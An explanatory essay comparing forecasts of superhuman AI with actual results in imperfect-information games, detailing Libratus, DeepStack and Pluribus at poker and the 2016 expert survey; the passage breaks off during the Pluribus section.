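# Predicted and actual dates for superhuman AI in poker, StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Diplomacy

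## What was predicted, and what would count as superhuman

Poker, StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Diplomacy are imperfect-information games, meaning that players cannot see everything that matters, such as an opponent's cards or troops. Between 2017 and 2022, five AI systems played against strong humans: Libratus and Pluribus at poker, AlphaStar at StarCraft II, OpenAI Five at Dota 2 and Cicero at Diplomacy. From 2016 onwards, machine-learning researchers, users of forecasting sites and players of the games predicted when AI would overtake the best humans. Comparing these predictions with the results is a small test of how well people foresee progress in AI.

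The test is harder to apply than it sounds. In StarCraft II, the same forecast can be judged too late, too early or about right. In a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers, the median forecast for AI matching the best players (the date by which forecasters, taken together, give the event a 50% chance) was 2021 or 2022, depending on how it is calculated. AlphaStar, from the Google-owned lab DeepMind, beat two professionals in December 2018, and by that standard the forecast looks about three years too late. But AlphaStar never beat the best player in the world. Scientific American reported that DeepMind considered its benchmark met, while other researchers disagreed. If the program must match the very best players while viewing the screen as a person does, the forecast was too early; Levermore (2023), who graded the survey in early 2023, counted the StarCraft prediction as still unmet.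 The forecast can also be defended as about right, because the researchers were estimating when a leading lab *could* do it, and perhaps DeepMind could have done it by 2021 if it had continued the work.

### Four games with hidden information

In no-limit Texas hold'em, the most relevant form of poker here, each player holds two private cards and may bet any amount up to everything they have on the table. StarCraft II is a real-time war game. *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (2025) describes players picking one of three races, gathering resources, constructing buildings and commanding armies with only partial information about the enemy. Professional matches typically last 20 to 30 minutes, with players taking hundreds of actions per minute. In Dota 2, two teams of five fight to destroy each other's base, and each team sees only the ground near its own units. Diplomacy has seven players, each running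 a European power before the First World War. Players can see all the pieces, but not the promises others have made to one another in private or their written orders, which everyone reveals at once.

The search method that won at chess fails in games with hidden information. A chess program looks a few moves ahead, estimates how good each resulting position is if both sides play well from there, and picks the move that leads to the best estimate. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) shows why this fails, using a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which any win or loss involving scissors counts double and one player chooses first but keeps the choice secret. The best strategy is to play rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. Against an opponent who plays that mix, rock, paper and scissors each earn zero on average. A program that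 looks one move ahead therefore values all three moves at zero, which gives it no basis for choosing the mix over playing rock every time, even though a player who always chooses rock will lose to paper as soon as the opponent notices.

In a game with hidden information, a position has no fixed value. In poker, a large bet with a weak hand works only if the same player also bets large with strong ones. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that the value of a decision depends on what the players did earlier and on what they would have done in situations that never arose. The most successful methods got around this by recasting the game in terms of what all players can see, but they need more computation as the amount of hidden information grows. Texas hold'em has only 1,326 possible private hands, which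 is manageable. Stratego, a board game in which each side conceals the identity of its pieces, has more than 10³³ possible arrangements, and human players stayed ahead of AI at the game until 2025.

### The 2016 survey

The most cited forecasts for poker and StarCraft come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). They contacted 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two of the leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 (21%) responded between 3 May and 28 June 2016. Of the respondents, 82% worked in academia. The questionnaire, which its designers expected to take about 12 minutes, covered topics from the automation of all human labour to the chance of human extinction. It included 32 "milestones", narrow tasks such as folding laundry or writing a bestseller. Grace and colleagues pointed out that many of these had forecast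 dates within a decade, so there would soon be evidence of how reliable the experts were.

Each respondent saw four of the 32 milestones, drawn at random, so far fewer than the full 352 respondents gave a forecast for any one milestone. Only 24 people gave a view on StarCraft, the fewest for any milestone, and 37 on poker. They were not chosen for their knowledge of the games.

Respondents estimated when each task would be "feasible". According to AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, a copy of the questionnaire from the research group that ran the survey, a task is feasible once a lab with top-level resources could get a system to do it in under a year, whether or not any lab chooses to. This makes the forecasts hard to check. A public success proves that the task was feasible by that date, and possibly up to a year earlier, but the lack of one proves very little because labs may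 have been working on something else. Levermore allowed an extra year and then counted only what labs had publicly achieved, which he admitted would probably undercount feasible tasks.

The StarCraft milestone was to "beat the best human Starcraft 2 players at least 50% of the time" when "given a video of the screen". A note under it listed what makes the game hard: continuous time, a huge number of possible actions, enemies only partly in view, and long-term plans such as preparing and hiding a surprise attack. The win rate is a modest target, since winning half the games shows parity rather than superiority. But the video requirement is demanding, because it rules out programs that read the positions and health of units directly from the game's software. The milestone sets no limit on how fast the program may issue commands, and command speed later became the main complaint about AlphaStar.

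Many readers may never have seen the video condition, because the StarCraft entry in the 2017 paper's list of milestones breaks off after "at least 50" and runs straight into the note on the game's difficulties. A percent sign probably caused the omission, since the typesetting language LaTeX ignores the rest of a line after one. The questionnaire that respondents filled in has the full sentence.

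The poker milestone is "Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker." The World Series is a festival with many tournaments in several kinds of poker. One reader who commented on *atari early*, a later blog post about the survey, would have taken the milestone to mean the Main Event, which is no-limit Texas hold'em. That is the natural reading, but respondents had no way to confirm it. "Well enough to win" is also a looser standard than it looks, because luck plays a large part in any one tournament and the winner need not be the best player.

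### One survey, several dates

For each milestone, about half the respondents gave the number of years until it had a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible, which Grace and colleagues call the fixed-probability framing. The others were given a fixed-years framing and estimated the chance that the task would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. A perfectly consistent forecaster's answers under both framings would be points on the same curve, which rises from 0% towards 100% over time.

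Forecasts differed depending on how the question was asked. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives separate medians for respondents who answered in years and those who estimated probabilities for fixed years. For StarCraft, the first group put the 90% point at ten years, while the second gave a 70% chance within ten years. The gap was larger for poker, with 90% after five and a half years in the first group and 70% after ten years in the second. AI Impacts found that people consistently gave later forecasts under the fixed-years framing, but "consistently" is a little too strong, at least for the milestones. Levermore checked ten of them and found later forecasts in five, no difference in three and earlier forecasts in two.

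Grace and colleagues knew of no good evidence on which framing produces better predictions, so they averaged over both. For each respondent they took the three answers and fitted a smooth curve *Fᵢ(t)*, the probability that the task is feasible within *t* years (technically the cumulative form of a gamma distribution, fitted by least squares). They then averaged the curves of all *n* respondents:

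*F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n*

The published median is the time at which this average reaches 50%. It comes to 6 years for StarCraft and 3.6 years for poker.

A plain median is simpler. The middle 50% date in the fixed-probability group is 5 years for StarCraft and 3 for poker. But this leaves out everyone who answered under the other framing, and it uses only one point from each respondent's forecast. Suppose two respondents both put their 50% date later than five years, but one sees a 45% chance within five years and the other sees 5%. They count the same in the plain median, although the second lowers the averaged curve's year-five figure much more.

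Counting from the middle of 2016, when the researchers answered, the figures become these dates:

| Figure | StarCraft II | Poker |
|---|---|---|
| Published aggregate, 50% chance | 6 years: mid-2022 | 3.6 years: about January 2020 |
| Fixed-probability median, 10% chance | 2 years: mid-2018 | 1 year: mid-2017 |
| Fixed-probability median, 50% chance | 5 years: mid-2021 | 3 years: mid-2019 |
| Fixed-probability median, 90% chance | 10 years: mid-2026 | 5.5 years: end of 2021 |
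| Fixed-years median, chance by mid-2026 | 70% | 70% |
| Fixed-years median, chance by mid-2036 | 90% | 90% |
| Fixed-years median, chance by mid-2066 | 99% | 99% |

Later writers have used different rows. In *Experts Predict When A.I. Will Beat Humans In Everything*, on the news site Inverse, Lubin used the aggregate and wrote that bots would likely be able to win the World Series of Poker after four years and beat humans at StarCraft after six. This turned a 50% chance into something close to a flat prediction. It also left unclear whether the years run from 2016, as they do, or from the paper's publication in 2017. *atari early* gives the poker forecast as three years, "i.e. 2019". The choice matters for poker because a success in the autumn of 2019 would come after the three-year date but before the four-year one.

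For StarCraft, the one-year gap between the two medians is probably smaller than the noise. If the 24 respondents split evenly between the framings, the five-year figure rests on about a dozen people, and a different dozen could easily have moved it by a year or more. Judging by the respondents' 10% and 90% points, a StarCraft success as early as mid-2018 or as late as 2026 would have been somewhat surprising but not absurd. The fixed-years answers are less helpful. Their medians are identical for the two games, presumably because a first checkpoint ten years out was too coarse to separate them.

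### Metaculus and the other two games

Eight of the 32 milestones concern games, including Go, Atari and Angry Birds, but none covers Dota 2 or Diplomacy. Forecasts for those two have to come from players, researchers who went on record, and forecasting sites.

One such site is Metaculus, which the physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin started. Anyone can sign up, submit probabilities and earn scores for accuracy. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* stresses that the site is not a prediction market, since nobody buys or sells anything. On a question about when something will happen, each user spreads probability over a range of dates. The site then combines the users' current forecasts into a "community prediction", a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. In the site's example of a yes-or-no question, three users forecast 80%, 60% and 20%, and the community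 prediction is 60%. When the user at 60% withdraws, it drops to 50%.

Metaculus users can change their forecasts until the question closes, which the survey respondents could not do. A Metaculus question therefore has a history of medians, and the last one, made with the most information, is often the easiest to find. Comparing a final Metaculus median from 2019 with a survey answer from 2016 gives Metaculus an unfair advantage.

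Only Metaculus administrators can resolve a question, which means deciding whether and when the event happened. They go by the written criteria, which Metaculus compares to a legal contract; the background text on the question page does not normally count. If the facts remain unclear, they resolve the question as ambiguous. If the facts are clear but a flaw in the question leaves no proper answer, they annul it, which they have been able to do since April 2023. Nobody receives a score in either case. This system is fair to forecasters, but a resolution applies only to the question as written, which may cover much less than a reader assumes.

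In Metaculus' *When will an AI system score an impressive defeat of a professional*, for example, 258 people forecast the first such defeat at StarCraft II. Their last median was 8 August 2019, and the middle half of their probability ran from 29 January 2019 to 29 July 2020. The question resolved as 24 January 2019, five days before that range, so the crowd had given less than a one-in-four chance to a date so early. (The first matches took place in December 2018, but DeepMind kept them secret at first, according to AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*.) The Metaculus median was about two years earlier than the survey's, partly because the users knew more by then. The events were also different, since Metaculus users were forecasting the defeat of a professional, not necessarily one of the best players, and a single match could count as an "impressive"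 win.

### A loose and a strict criterion

We can distinguish such events by applying two criteria to every game. An AI meets the **loose criterion** when it wins a match or series against professional or expert players under any rules, even if the designers restrict the game to one map or a few characters, or the program has advantages that no person has. It meets the **strict criterion** when it reliably beats the best players at the full game, with roughly human sight and speed. Used carefully, "superhuman" refers to the strict criterion, because it means playing reliably better than the best humans, which one win over one professional does not show.

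Whether a program wins "reliably" depends partly on how many games it plays. A program exactly as good as its human opponent will still sweep a five-game series about once in 32 tries, so a single sweep is suggestive but hardly conclusive. Sokota and colleagues' Stratego result is much stronger evidence. Their program Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion and the most decorated player in the game's history, and won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. If the two had been equally good, Ataraxos would have had about a 0.03% chance (17 in 65,536) of winning at least 15 of the 16 decisive games. That calculation treats the games as independent, which they were not, as Sokota and colleagues acknowledge. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses, knew that the program would not adapt to him, and earned $100 for each win on top of his fee. These conditions strengthen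 the result, because a strategy that surprises people once may fail after they have studied it.

A second recent case involves Generals.io, a real-time strategy game with hidden information that is closer to StarCraft but much simpler. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent that finished first in all ten weekly standings during two months on the public ladder and beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18. The strict criterion calls for this kind of record, with many games, open competition and named top players. There is no fixed number of games required, and it would be unreasonable to demand 256 against one opponent in Diplomacy, a seven-player game that lasts hours, but the case for "superhuman" weakens the further a result falls short of this record.

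The condition on sight and speed matters mainly for StarCraft and Dota, which run in real time. A program that sees the whole map is no longer playing an imperfect-information game. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* notes that StarCraft's built-in opponent has live information about what the other player is doing. Speed is more contentious, because one could argue that it is a real skill and that nobody discounts a chess program for calculating quickly. The usual measure is actions per minute (APM), the number of commands a player gives each minute. A program that gives precise commands faster than any human can may win with only ordinary strategy. People asking when AI would master StarCraft mostly wanted to know about planning and judgement under uncertainty, and such a win would not demonstrate either.

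Neither criterion exactly matches the 2016 milestones. A program that won exactly half its games against the best StarCraft players from screen video would meet the survey's wording but not the strict criterion, which requires it to be better than them. One that beat them all while reading unit data through a software interface, with its view and speed held to human levels, could meet the strict criterion but not the survey's wording. The StarCraft milestone is still much closer to the strict criterion than to the loose one, so it is unfair to call the researchers too pessimistic just because a professional lost in 2018.

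Many StarCraft results meet neither criterion. In *JEV-Star* (2026), an agent that uses OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 for planning won all four of its completed matches against built-in opponents that do not cheat, including two against the strongest of them. The opponents were programs, so even the loose criterion does not apply, and the agent worked from structured game data rather than images of the screen.

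## Two-player poker: Libratus in January 2017

Few people put a date on when a program would overtake the best no-limit hold'em players, and those who did were mostly building the programs or playing against them. They had in mind the two-player ("heads-up") game, which was the main test for poker programs because opponents cannot collude and a weak third player cannot hand someone else the win. Tartanian7, a program by Carnegie Mellon University computer scientist Tuomas Sandholm, won the 2014 competition between poker bots. In Card Player's *Poker Bot*, an interview about the program, Sandholm conjectured that it was already better than the top professionals, though he admitted that nobody had run a controlled match.

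### Claudico's loss and the forecasts around it

The match ran from 24 April to 8 May 2015 at Rivers Casino in Pittsburgh, and the program lost. Claudico, an improved Tartanian7, played 80,000 hands against four heads-up specialists, Doug Polk, Dong Kim, Bjorn Li and Jason Les. All four had been confident of crushing it, according to Walters and Watts (2015) in *Poker Pros Lead at Halfway Point of "Brains Vs. Artificial Intelligence"*. Ganzfried (2015), one of Claudico's developers, reported in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* that the players finished 732,713 chips ahead.

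A chip total is hard to interpret without the stakes and the number of hands, so researchers convert it to mbb/hand, or thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) won per hand. The big blind in this match was 100 chips. The humans won 732,713 / 80,000 ≈ 9.16 chips per hand, which is 0.0916 big blinds, or about 92 mbb/hand. Professionals consider 50 mbb/hand a sizable margin, according to *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid et al., 2017). Someone who folded every hand would lose 750 mbb/hand, because the two players take turns posting the big blind (1,000 mbb) and the small blind (500 mbb).

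Carnegie Mellon nevertheless announced a "statistical tie" in Spice and Watts (2015), *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest*. The result was significant at the 90% level but not at the usual 95%, and a later thesis, *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), describes it as on the very edge of statistical significance. "Tie" is too generous, because narrowly missing a significance threshold does not show that two sides are equal, and the best single estimate was still that the humans were better by a wide margin. Polk told the Los Angeles Times he doubted that the developers would have called it a tie if they had been ahead.

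The clearest dated forecast appeared two weeks after the match, in the Los Angeles Times' *Artificial intelligence bot vs. the poker pros* (2015). Michael Bowling, who led a rival poker group at the University of Alberta, estimated that mastery of the no-limit game was one to three years away, or between May 2016 and May 2018. Les was impressed by how much Claudico had improved on Tartanian7 in eight months, and Spice and Watts suggested that at that pace the program might need only another year. Sandholm expected a clear win "soon". Les expected the bots to crush the professionals eventually but gave no date.

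Bettors were more sceptical. Spice (2017), in *Poker Play Begins in "Brains Vs. AI"*, reported Sandholm as saying that international betting sites had odds of between 4-to-1 and 5-to-1 against his new program, Libratus, on 11 January 2017, the day its match against professionals began. Those odds imply a 17–20% chance of winning, or slightly less after the bookmakers' cut. Darrow (2017), in *In Latest Man Vs. Machine Battle, the Machine is Winning*, also reported that oddsmakers favoured the humans. Sandholm later recalled, in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Tuomas Sandholm*, that he had thought the chances were about even, but by then he knew the result. The odds were for a single match, so they do not show when bettors expected a program to win. Outsiders also had little evidence to judge by besides Claudico's defeat. Les compared Libratus to a player who had practised in Antarctica for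 years and was only now starting to play other people.

### How Libratus worked

Sandholm built Libratus with Noam Brown, a doctoral student who had also worked on Claudico. They designed it to approximate a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only their own. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does, so the program does not need to study its opponent. But heads-up no-limit hold'em has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, far too many to work through even once. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* describes how they combined a rough strategy for the whole game, called the blueprint, with detailed calculations during play and repairs overnight.

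Libratus first computed a strategy, called the blueprint, by solving a smaller version of poker. This version allowed only some bet sizes, since a bet of $101 calls for much the same response as a bet of $100. It also treated similar hands as identical in the last two of the four betting rounds, which reduced the 2.4 billion possible combinations of cards in the final round to 1.25 million groups. These simplifications cut the game to about 10¹² decision points, according to *Libratus*, a shorter paper by Brown and Sandholm.

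Libratus learned to play the smaller game through self-play, using a method called counterfactual regret minimization. At each decision the program works out what every available action would have earned and compares it with what its current mix of actions earned on average. The difference is the action's regret, and the program keeps a running total:

*new regret for action a = old regret for a + (value of a − average value of the current mix)*

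The next time the algorithm reaches the same decision, it is more likely to choose actions with higher total regret. Under regret matching, the most common rule, it skips actions with negative totals and plays each of the others with probability proportional to its total.

Suppose the program has put 100 chips into the pot and must fold, call or raise. It has no experience yet, so it gives each action a one-third chance. In this simulated hand, folding would lose the 100 chips, calling would win 100 and raising would win 150. The average is 50, so the regrets are −150 for folding, +50 for calling and +100 for raising. Next time, the program calls one time in three, raises two times in three and never folds. The table adds a second, less fortunate hand with the same private cards:

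| | Fold | Call | Raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of choosing it, first hand | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Chips it would earn | −100 | +100 | +150 |
| Regret after the first hand | −150 | +50 | +100 |
| Chance of choosing it, second hand | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Chips it would earn | −100 | −250 | −400 |
| Change in regret (average is −350) | +250 | +100 | −50 |
| Total regret after the second hand | +100 | +150 | +50 |
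| Chance of choosing it, third hand | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |

The chances change a lot at first, but their average over a very large number of hands approaches an equilibrium of the smaller game. The program learns to bluff through the same process, because raising with bad cards sometimes earns more than folding them. Brown and Sandholm made the process about three times faster by having the program mostly skip actions with very negative regret.

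**Solving the rest of the hand during play.** Rounding bets had been Claudico's worst weakness. If an opponent bet 100 chips into a pot of 500, and the nearest options in the simplified game were no bet and a quarter of the pot, Claudico treated the bet as no bet one time in six. Ganzfried describes a hand in which rounding made Claudico act as though it had put in about 7,000 chips when it had put in close to 10,000. It then folded, although it needed about a 25% chance of winning to justify a call and had about 33% against the opponent's actual hand. The professionals knew about the flaw and tried to exploit it.

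Libratus avoided most of this by recalculating when play reached the third betting round, or earlier if little of the game remained. The new calculation treated every possible hand separately and used the exact size of the opponent's bet. If the opponent then made another bet that the calculation did not include, Libratus solved the rest of the game again.

A program cannot safely solve part of a poker hand in isolation because, as the rock-paper-scissors example showed, the value of a move depends on the player's whole strategy. Earlier programs assumed that the opponent had followed the blueprint so far, which an opponent could exploit by playing differently. For each hand the opponent might hold, Libratus instead used the blueprint to estimate what the hand was worth at that point, say 300 chips for a pair of aces. It then added an imaginary choice to the start of the calculation, in which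 the opponent could either take the 300 chips or play on. If a proposed strategy would let an opponent with aces earn 350, the opponent would play on, so the calculation moved towards strategies that left no hand better off than its estimate. An opponent therefore had little to gain by steering play into that position.

The safeguard depends on the accuracy of the blueprint's estimates. Exploitability is how much more a strategy loses to a perfect opponent than an equilibrium strategy would. Brown and Sandholm proved that if every estimate is within Δ of the correct value, the strategy's exploitability is at most 2Δ higher than with the best possible play in those late positions. In one version of poker small enough for exact calculation, they found that solving late positions without the safeguard raised exploitability from 41 to 397 mbb/hand, while solving them with it lowered it to below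 10. Even so, Libratus left out the safeguard when it first reached the third round, because the simpler method often works well in practice.

**Overnight repairs.** In the first two betting rounds Libratus mostly followed the blueprint, so it still had to round unusual bets. Each night it picked three first-round bet sizes, based on how often its opponents had used them and how far they were from the nearest size in the blueprint. It calculated proper responses to them on a supercomputer and added those that were ready by morning. The professionals' search for weaknesses thus helped the program improve. But Libratus did not model individual opponents, and the repairs would work against anyone. In a Reddit question-and-answer session, *We are Professor Tuomas Sandholm and Noam Brown at CMU* (No-Limit-AI, 2017), Brown and Sandholm said that it never looked at its opponents' cards, even after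 a hand had revealed them.

Libratus's calculations during play seem to have mattered most. Its blueprint alone lost to Baby Tartanian8, the best earlier program, by 8 mbb/hand, which is within the margin of error. With the full system for solving the rest of the hand, Libratus won by 63 ± 28 mbb/hand.

### The match

Libratus played 120,000 hands from 11 to 30 January 2017 at the same casino. Its opponents were Kim and Les, who had both faced Claudico, and two other heads-up specialists, Jimmy Chou and Daniel McAulay. They shared a $200,000 prize pool. Each was guaranteed $20,000, and the rest depended on how far each finished ahead of the worst-performing human, so all four had a reason to keep trying even when the team was losing.

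The organisers used mirrored deals to reduce luck. They paired the professionals, and one member of each pair received the cards that Libratus held against the other. Ganzfried gives an example from the Claudico match, which used the same system. A human with two aces wins $5,000 from the computer's two kings. In the mirrored hand, the computer has the aces and wins $10,000 from the other human's kings, which suggests that the computer played better overall. Mirroring does not remove all luck, because the two hands can develop differently and chance still affects which bluffs work.

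Libratus won by 147 mbb/hand. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* reports a final lead of 1,766,250 chips, which gives the same figure, since it works out to 14.7 chips per hand with a big blind of 100. Brown and Sandholm give a p-value of 0.0002, meaning that equally good players would produce a result this lopsided about once in 5,000 matches. This assumes that the hands were independent, which is not quite true because both sides adapted during the match. The p-value implies a standard error of about 40 mbb/hand, so Libratus's true advantage was plausibly between very roughly 70 and 225 mbb/hand. The size of the advantage is therefore quite uncertain, but the win is hard to attribute to luck.

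The results against individuals are weaker evidence. All four professionals lost, but Kim lost only about 86,000 chips, according to TribLive, a Pittsburgh news site. If he played a quarter of the hands, that is 29 mbb/hand, a margin that luck could easily produce over 30,000 hands. One of four players will usually do noticeably better than the rest by chance, so his score isn't evidence that he had found an effective strategy against Libratus.

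The humans never led, though they came close on the sixth day. *CMU Artificial Intelligence Is Tough Poker Player* (Spice and Allen, 2017) reported that Libratus was ahead by 459,154 chips after nine days and 49,240 hands. That is 93 mbb/hand, about the same margin by which Claudico had lost. Libratus won about 185 mbb/hand over the remaining hands. The increase could easily be luck, because it is only slightly larger than its standard error. The overnight repairs could also explain it, and Chou said during the match that the bot was getting better every day.

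### DeepStack's earlier win over a weaker field

DeepStack, a program from Bowling's group in Alberta and colleagues in Prague, had beaten professionals at no-limit hold'em a month before Libratus did. Between 7 November and 12 December 2016 it played 44,852 hands online against 33 professionals from 17 countries and won by 492 mbb/hand.

DeepStack also solved the game during play, but at every decision and without a blueprint. It looked a few moves ahead and used a neural network to estimate what each possible hand would be worth after that. Moravčík and colleagues judged the results with AIVAT, a statistical method that subtracts an estimate of how much the cards and DeepStack's own random choices affected each hand. The adjusted margin was 486, and AIVAT removed so much noise that a 3,000-hand match could be conclusive.

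DeepStack's margin was more than three times Libratus's, probably because its opponents were weaker. Moravčík and colleagues recruited self-described professional poker players, but Brown and Sandholm object that they did not specialize in the heads-up game. Only 11 of the 33 completed the requested 3,000 hands. The top three won prizes of 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars, so most players had little money at stake. DeepStack beat the 11 who finished by 394 mbb/hand, less than its overall margin. The best of them lost by 70 mbb/hand, which was not statistically significant.

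None of this proves that DeepStack was weaker than Libratus. Moravčík and colleagues ran a test that searches for bets a program handles badly. It found ways to win more than 3,000 mbb/hand from each of three leading older bots, but none that worked against DeepStack. But nobody had shown DeepStack beating an earlier top program. Brown and Sandholm said the DeepStack team turned down a match against Baby Tartanian8 in December 2017. DeepStack might also have beaten Chou and Kim, but its match could not show that.

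### Which criterion Libratus met

DeepStack met the loose criterion for no-limit hold'em by 12 December 2016. If poker with fixed bet sizes counts, the Alberta program Polaris met it in 2008, when it won three matches, lost two and tied one against six professionals in heads-up limit hold'em.

The strict criterion is harder to judge, because several features of the match could count against Libratus. One is its computing power. Libratus used about 25 million core-hours on a supercomputer, 13 million of them for experiments and evaluation, and each game needed 50 of the machine's nodes for calculations during play. DeepStack made its decisions in under five seconds on a single graphics card. This comparison is relevant to how much computing power a program needs to play at this level, but not to whether Libratus outplayed the humans. Poker players take turns, so the program could not win through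 faster reactions, and it had access only to its own cards, the shared cards and the bets. If anything, the conditions favoured the humans, because Brown and Sandholm had agreed that Libratus would ignore how long its opponents took to act, while the professionals could draw conclusions from Libratus's timing.

The format was also narrower than poker as most people play it. Both players' stacks reset to 20,000 chips, or 200 big blinds, before every hand. Researchers like this because it makes every hand a fresh sample of the same game. In a tournament, stacks grow and shrink, and the right strategy changes with them. Libratus had prepared only for stacks of 200 big blinds, and the match provides no evidence about how well it would have played with other stack sizes. Preparing for more of them would presumably have taken more computing time but no new ideas.

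Having only two players is a more serious limit. With three or more, an equilibrium strategy is no longer guaranteed not to lose on average. In an article published after the match, Bloomberg News described an experiment by Bowling in which two bots that played nearly perfect poker played against a third that raised recklessly. The reckless bot lost a little, one of the good bots won a lot, and the other good bot lost heavily. Libratus's win therefore could not settle the 2016 survey's forecast about the World Series of Poker, where most events have full tables. The later program Pluribus provides more direct evidence about that forecast.

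The choice of opponents leaves the most doubt about the result. Brown and Sandholm describe all four as top-10 specialists, but such rankings are informal. In 2015, Polk had ranked himself first in the world and Kim second, and other players also ranked Polk first. Neither Polk nor Li, who had won by far the most against Claudico, played Libratus. Polk might have done better than the four who played, since strong players do sometimes beat each other by margins as large as Libratus's. He had once beaten another professional, Ben Sulsky, by 247 mbb/hand over 15,000 hands. But Libratus narrowly beat Kim, and the four specialists failed to find a lasting weakness in 20 days, despite a financial incentive to do so.

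On balance, Libratus met the strict criterion for heads-up no-limit hold'em with 200-big-blind stacks on 30 January 2017. This was 20 months after Bowling forecast that it would take one to three years, so the result fell near the middle of his range. Sandholm's 2014 conjecture was too early, and the bettors had wrongly backed the human players less than three weeks before the match ended.

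## Six-player poker: Pluribus and the World Series of Poker forecast

In July 2019 Brown and Sandholm, the developers of Libratus, published *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* in *Science*. The paper describes Pluribus, a program for six-player no-limit hold'em, and two experiments. Based on the results, Brown and Sandholm judged Pluribus stronger than top professionals. These experiments are the best evidence on the 2016 survey's poker forecast.

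### Why a third player removes the guarantee

An equilibrium strategy is safe with two players, even if the opponent has worked out a different equilibrium, but not with three or more. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a spot on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. On a ring marked like a clock, three players are in equilibrium at 12, 4 and 8, at 1, 5 and 9, or at 2, 6 and 10. Suppose Ann follows the first arrangement and stands at 12, Ben follows the second and stands at 5, and Cara follows the third and stands at 10. Ann and Cara are then two hours apart instead of four, although everyone followed an equilibrium. In poker, a third player's mistakes can do similar damage, as in Bowling's experiment with the reckless bot.

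Equilibria are also much harder to find. The best complete methods for three or more players can handle only games with a handful of strategies per player. Regret minimization, the self-play method behind Libratus, can still be run on such games, but nobody has proved that it approaches an equilibrium in them. Brown and Sandholm therefore gave up on equilibrium as the goal and tried to build a program that consistently beat elite humans. The matches matter more as evidence for Pluribus than they did for Libratus, because Pluribus had no comparable theoretical guarantee.

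### How Pluribus worked

Like Libratus, Pluribus began with a blueprint, which it learned through self-play without any human hands. The first rounds of self-play are nearly random, and in ordinary regret minimization they influence the strategy for a long time: after *T* rounds, the first still has a weight of 1/*T*. In early training, Brown and Sandholm multiplied the regrets from each round by its number, which reduces the first round's weight to

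*1 / (1 + 2 + … + T) = 2 / [T(T + 1)]*

After 100 training rounds, the first one counts for about 0.02% of the total instead of 1%. *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019) suggests that this made learning about three times faster.

Computing Pluribus's blueprint took eight days on one 64-core server, or 12,400 core-hours, which would have cost about $144 at the cloud-computing prices of the time. The whole Libratus project had used about 25 million core-hours.

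The most important improvement was that Pluribus looked only part of the way ahead during play and estimated what each stopping point was worth. Libratus had solved the rest of a hand to the end, which becomes impractical with six players because each extra player multiplies the ways a hand can continue. A single fixed estimate for each stopping point would fail, as it does in rock-paper-scissors, so Pluribus assumed that every player still in the hand, itself included, could choose among four ways of playing the remainder. These were the blueprint and three versions of it that leaned towards folding, calling or raising.

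If Pluribus bet large only with its best hands, opponents who could switch to a strategy that folds more would lose little to those bets, so the search favours a plan that includes some bluffs. Before playing its actual hand, Pluribus also calculated how it would play every hand it could hold at that point, which stopped its bets from giving away its cards. Brown and Sandholm estimate that limiting the depth of the search reduced the computation and memory required by a factor of at least 100,000. Pluribus ran on two ordinary processors and took about 20 seconds per hand when playing copies of itself, roughly twice as fast as professionals play.

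### Five professionals and one Pluribus

In the main experiment, Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time. The pool had 13 players, all with more than $1 million in poker winnings, and included the four who had lost to Libratus. The humans knew which player was the program and could track its habits from day to day. They shared $50,000, each earning between $0.40 and $1.60 a hand depending on their results. Brown and Sandholm report that Pluribus won 47.7 mbb/hand, with a standard error of 25.0 and a p-value of 0.028.

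But Pluribus actually lost chips. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, give its raw result as −70 mbb/hand, with a standard error of 88. That would be a loss of about $7 a hand if each chip were worth a dollar. Facebook AI, where Brown worked by then, wrote that Pluribus would have won about $5 a hand at the same chip value. That figure comes from AIVAT, the method for removing luck that Moravčík and colleagues had also used for DeepStack.

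Without such a method, 10,000 hands are too few to show an advantage of 48 mbb/hand at the usual 5% level. The standard error would have to fall from 88 to about 29 mbb/hand. Since it shrinks with the square root of the number of hands, this would take about 10,000 × (88/29)² ≈ 92,000 hands, or 110 days at the pace of the experiment.

**How AIVAT removes luck.** The method looks at events whose probabilities are known, namely the deal of the cards and Pluribus's own random choices. For each one it makes a correction:

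*adjusted result = actual result − estimated value after the event + average estimated value over everything that could have happened*

Suppose Pluribus's position is worth an estimated 100 chips on average before the last card. If a lucky card raises the estimate to 900 and Pluribus wins 1,000, the adjusted result is 1,000 − 900 + 100 = 200 chips. If an unlucky card instead lowers the estimate to −300 and Pluribus loses 250, the adjusted result is −250 + 300 + 100 = 150 chips. The adjustment reduces the gap between the two outcomes from 1,250 chips to 50.

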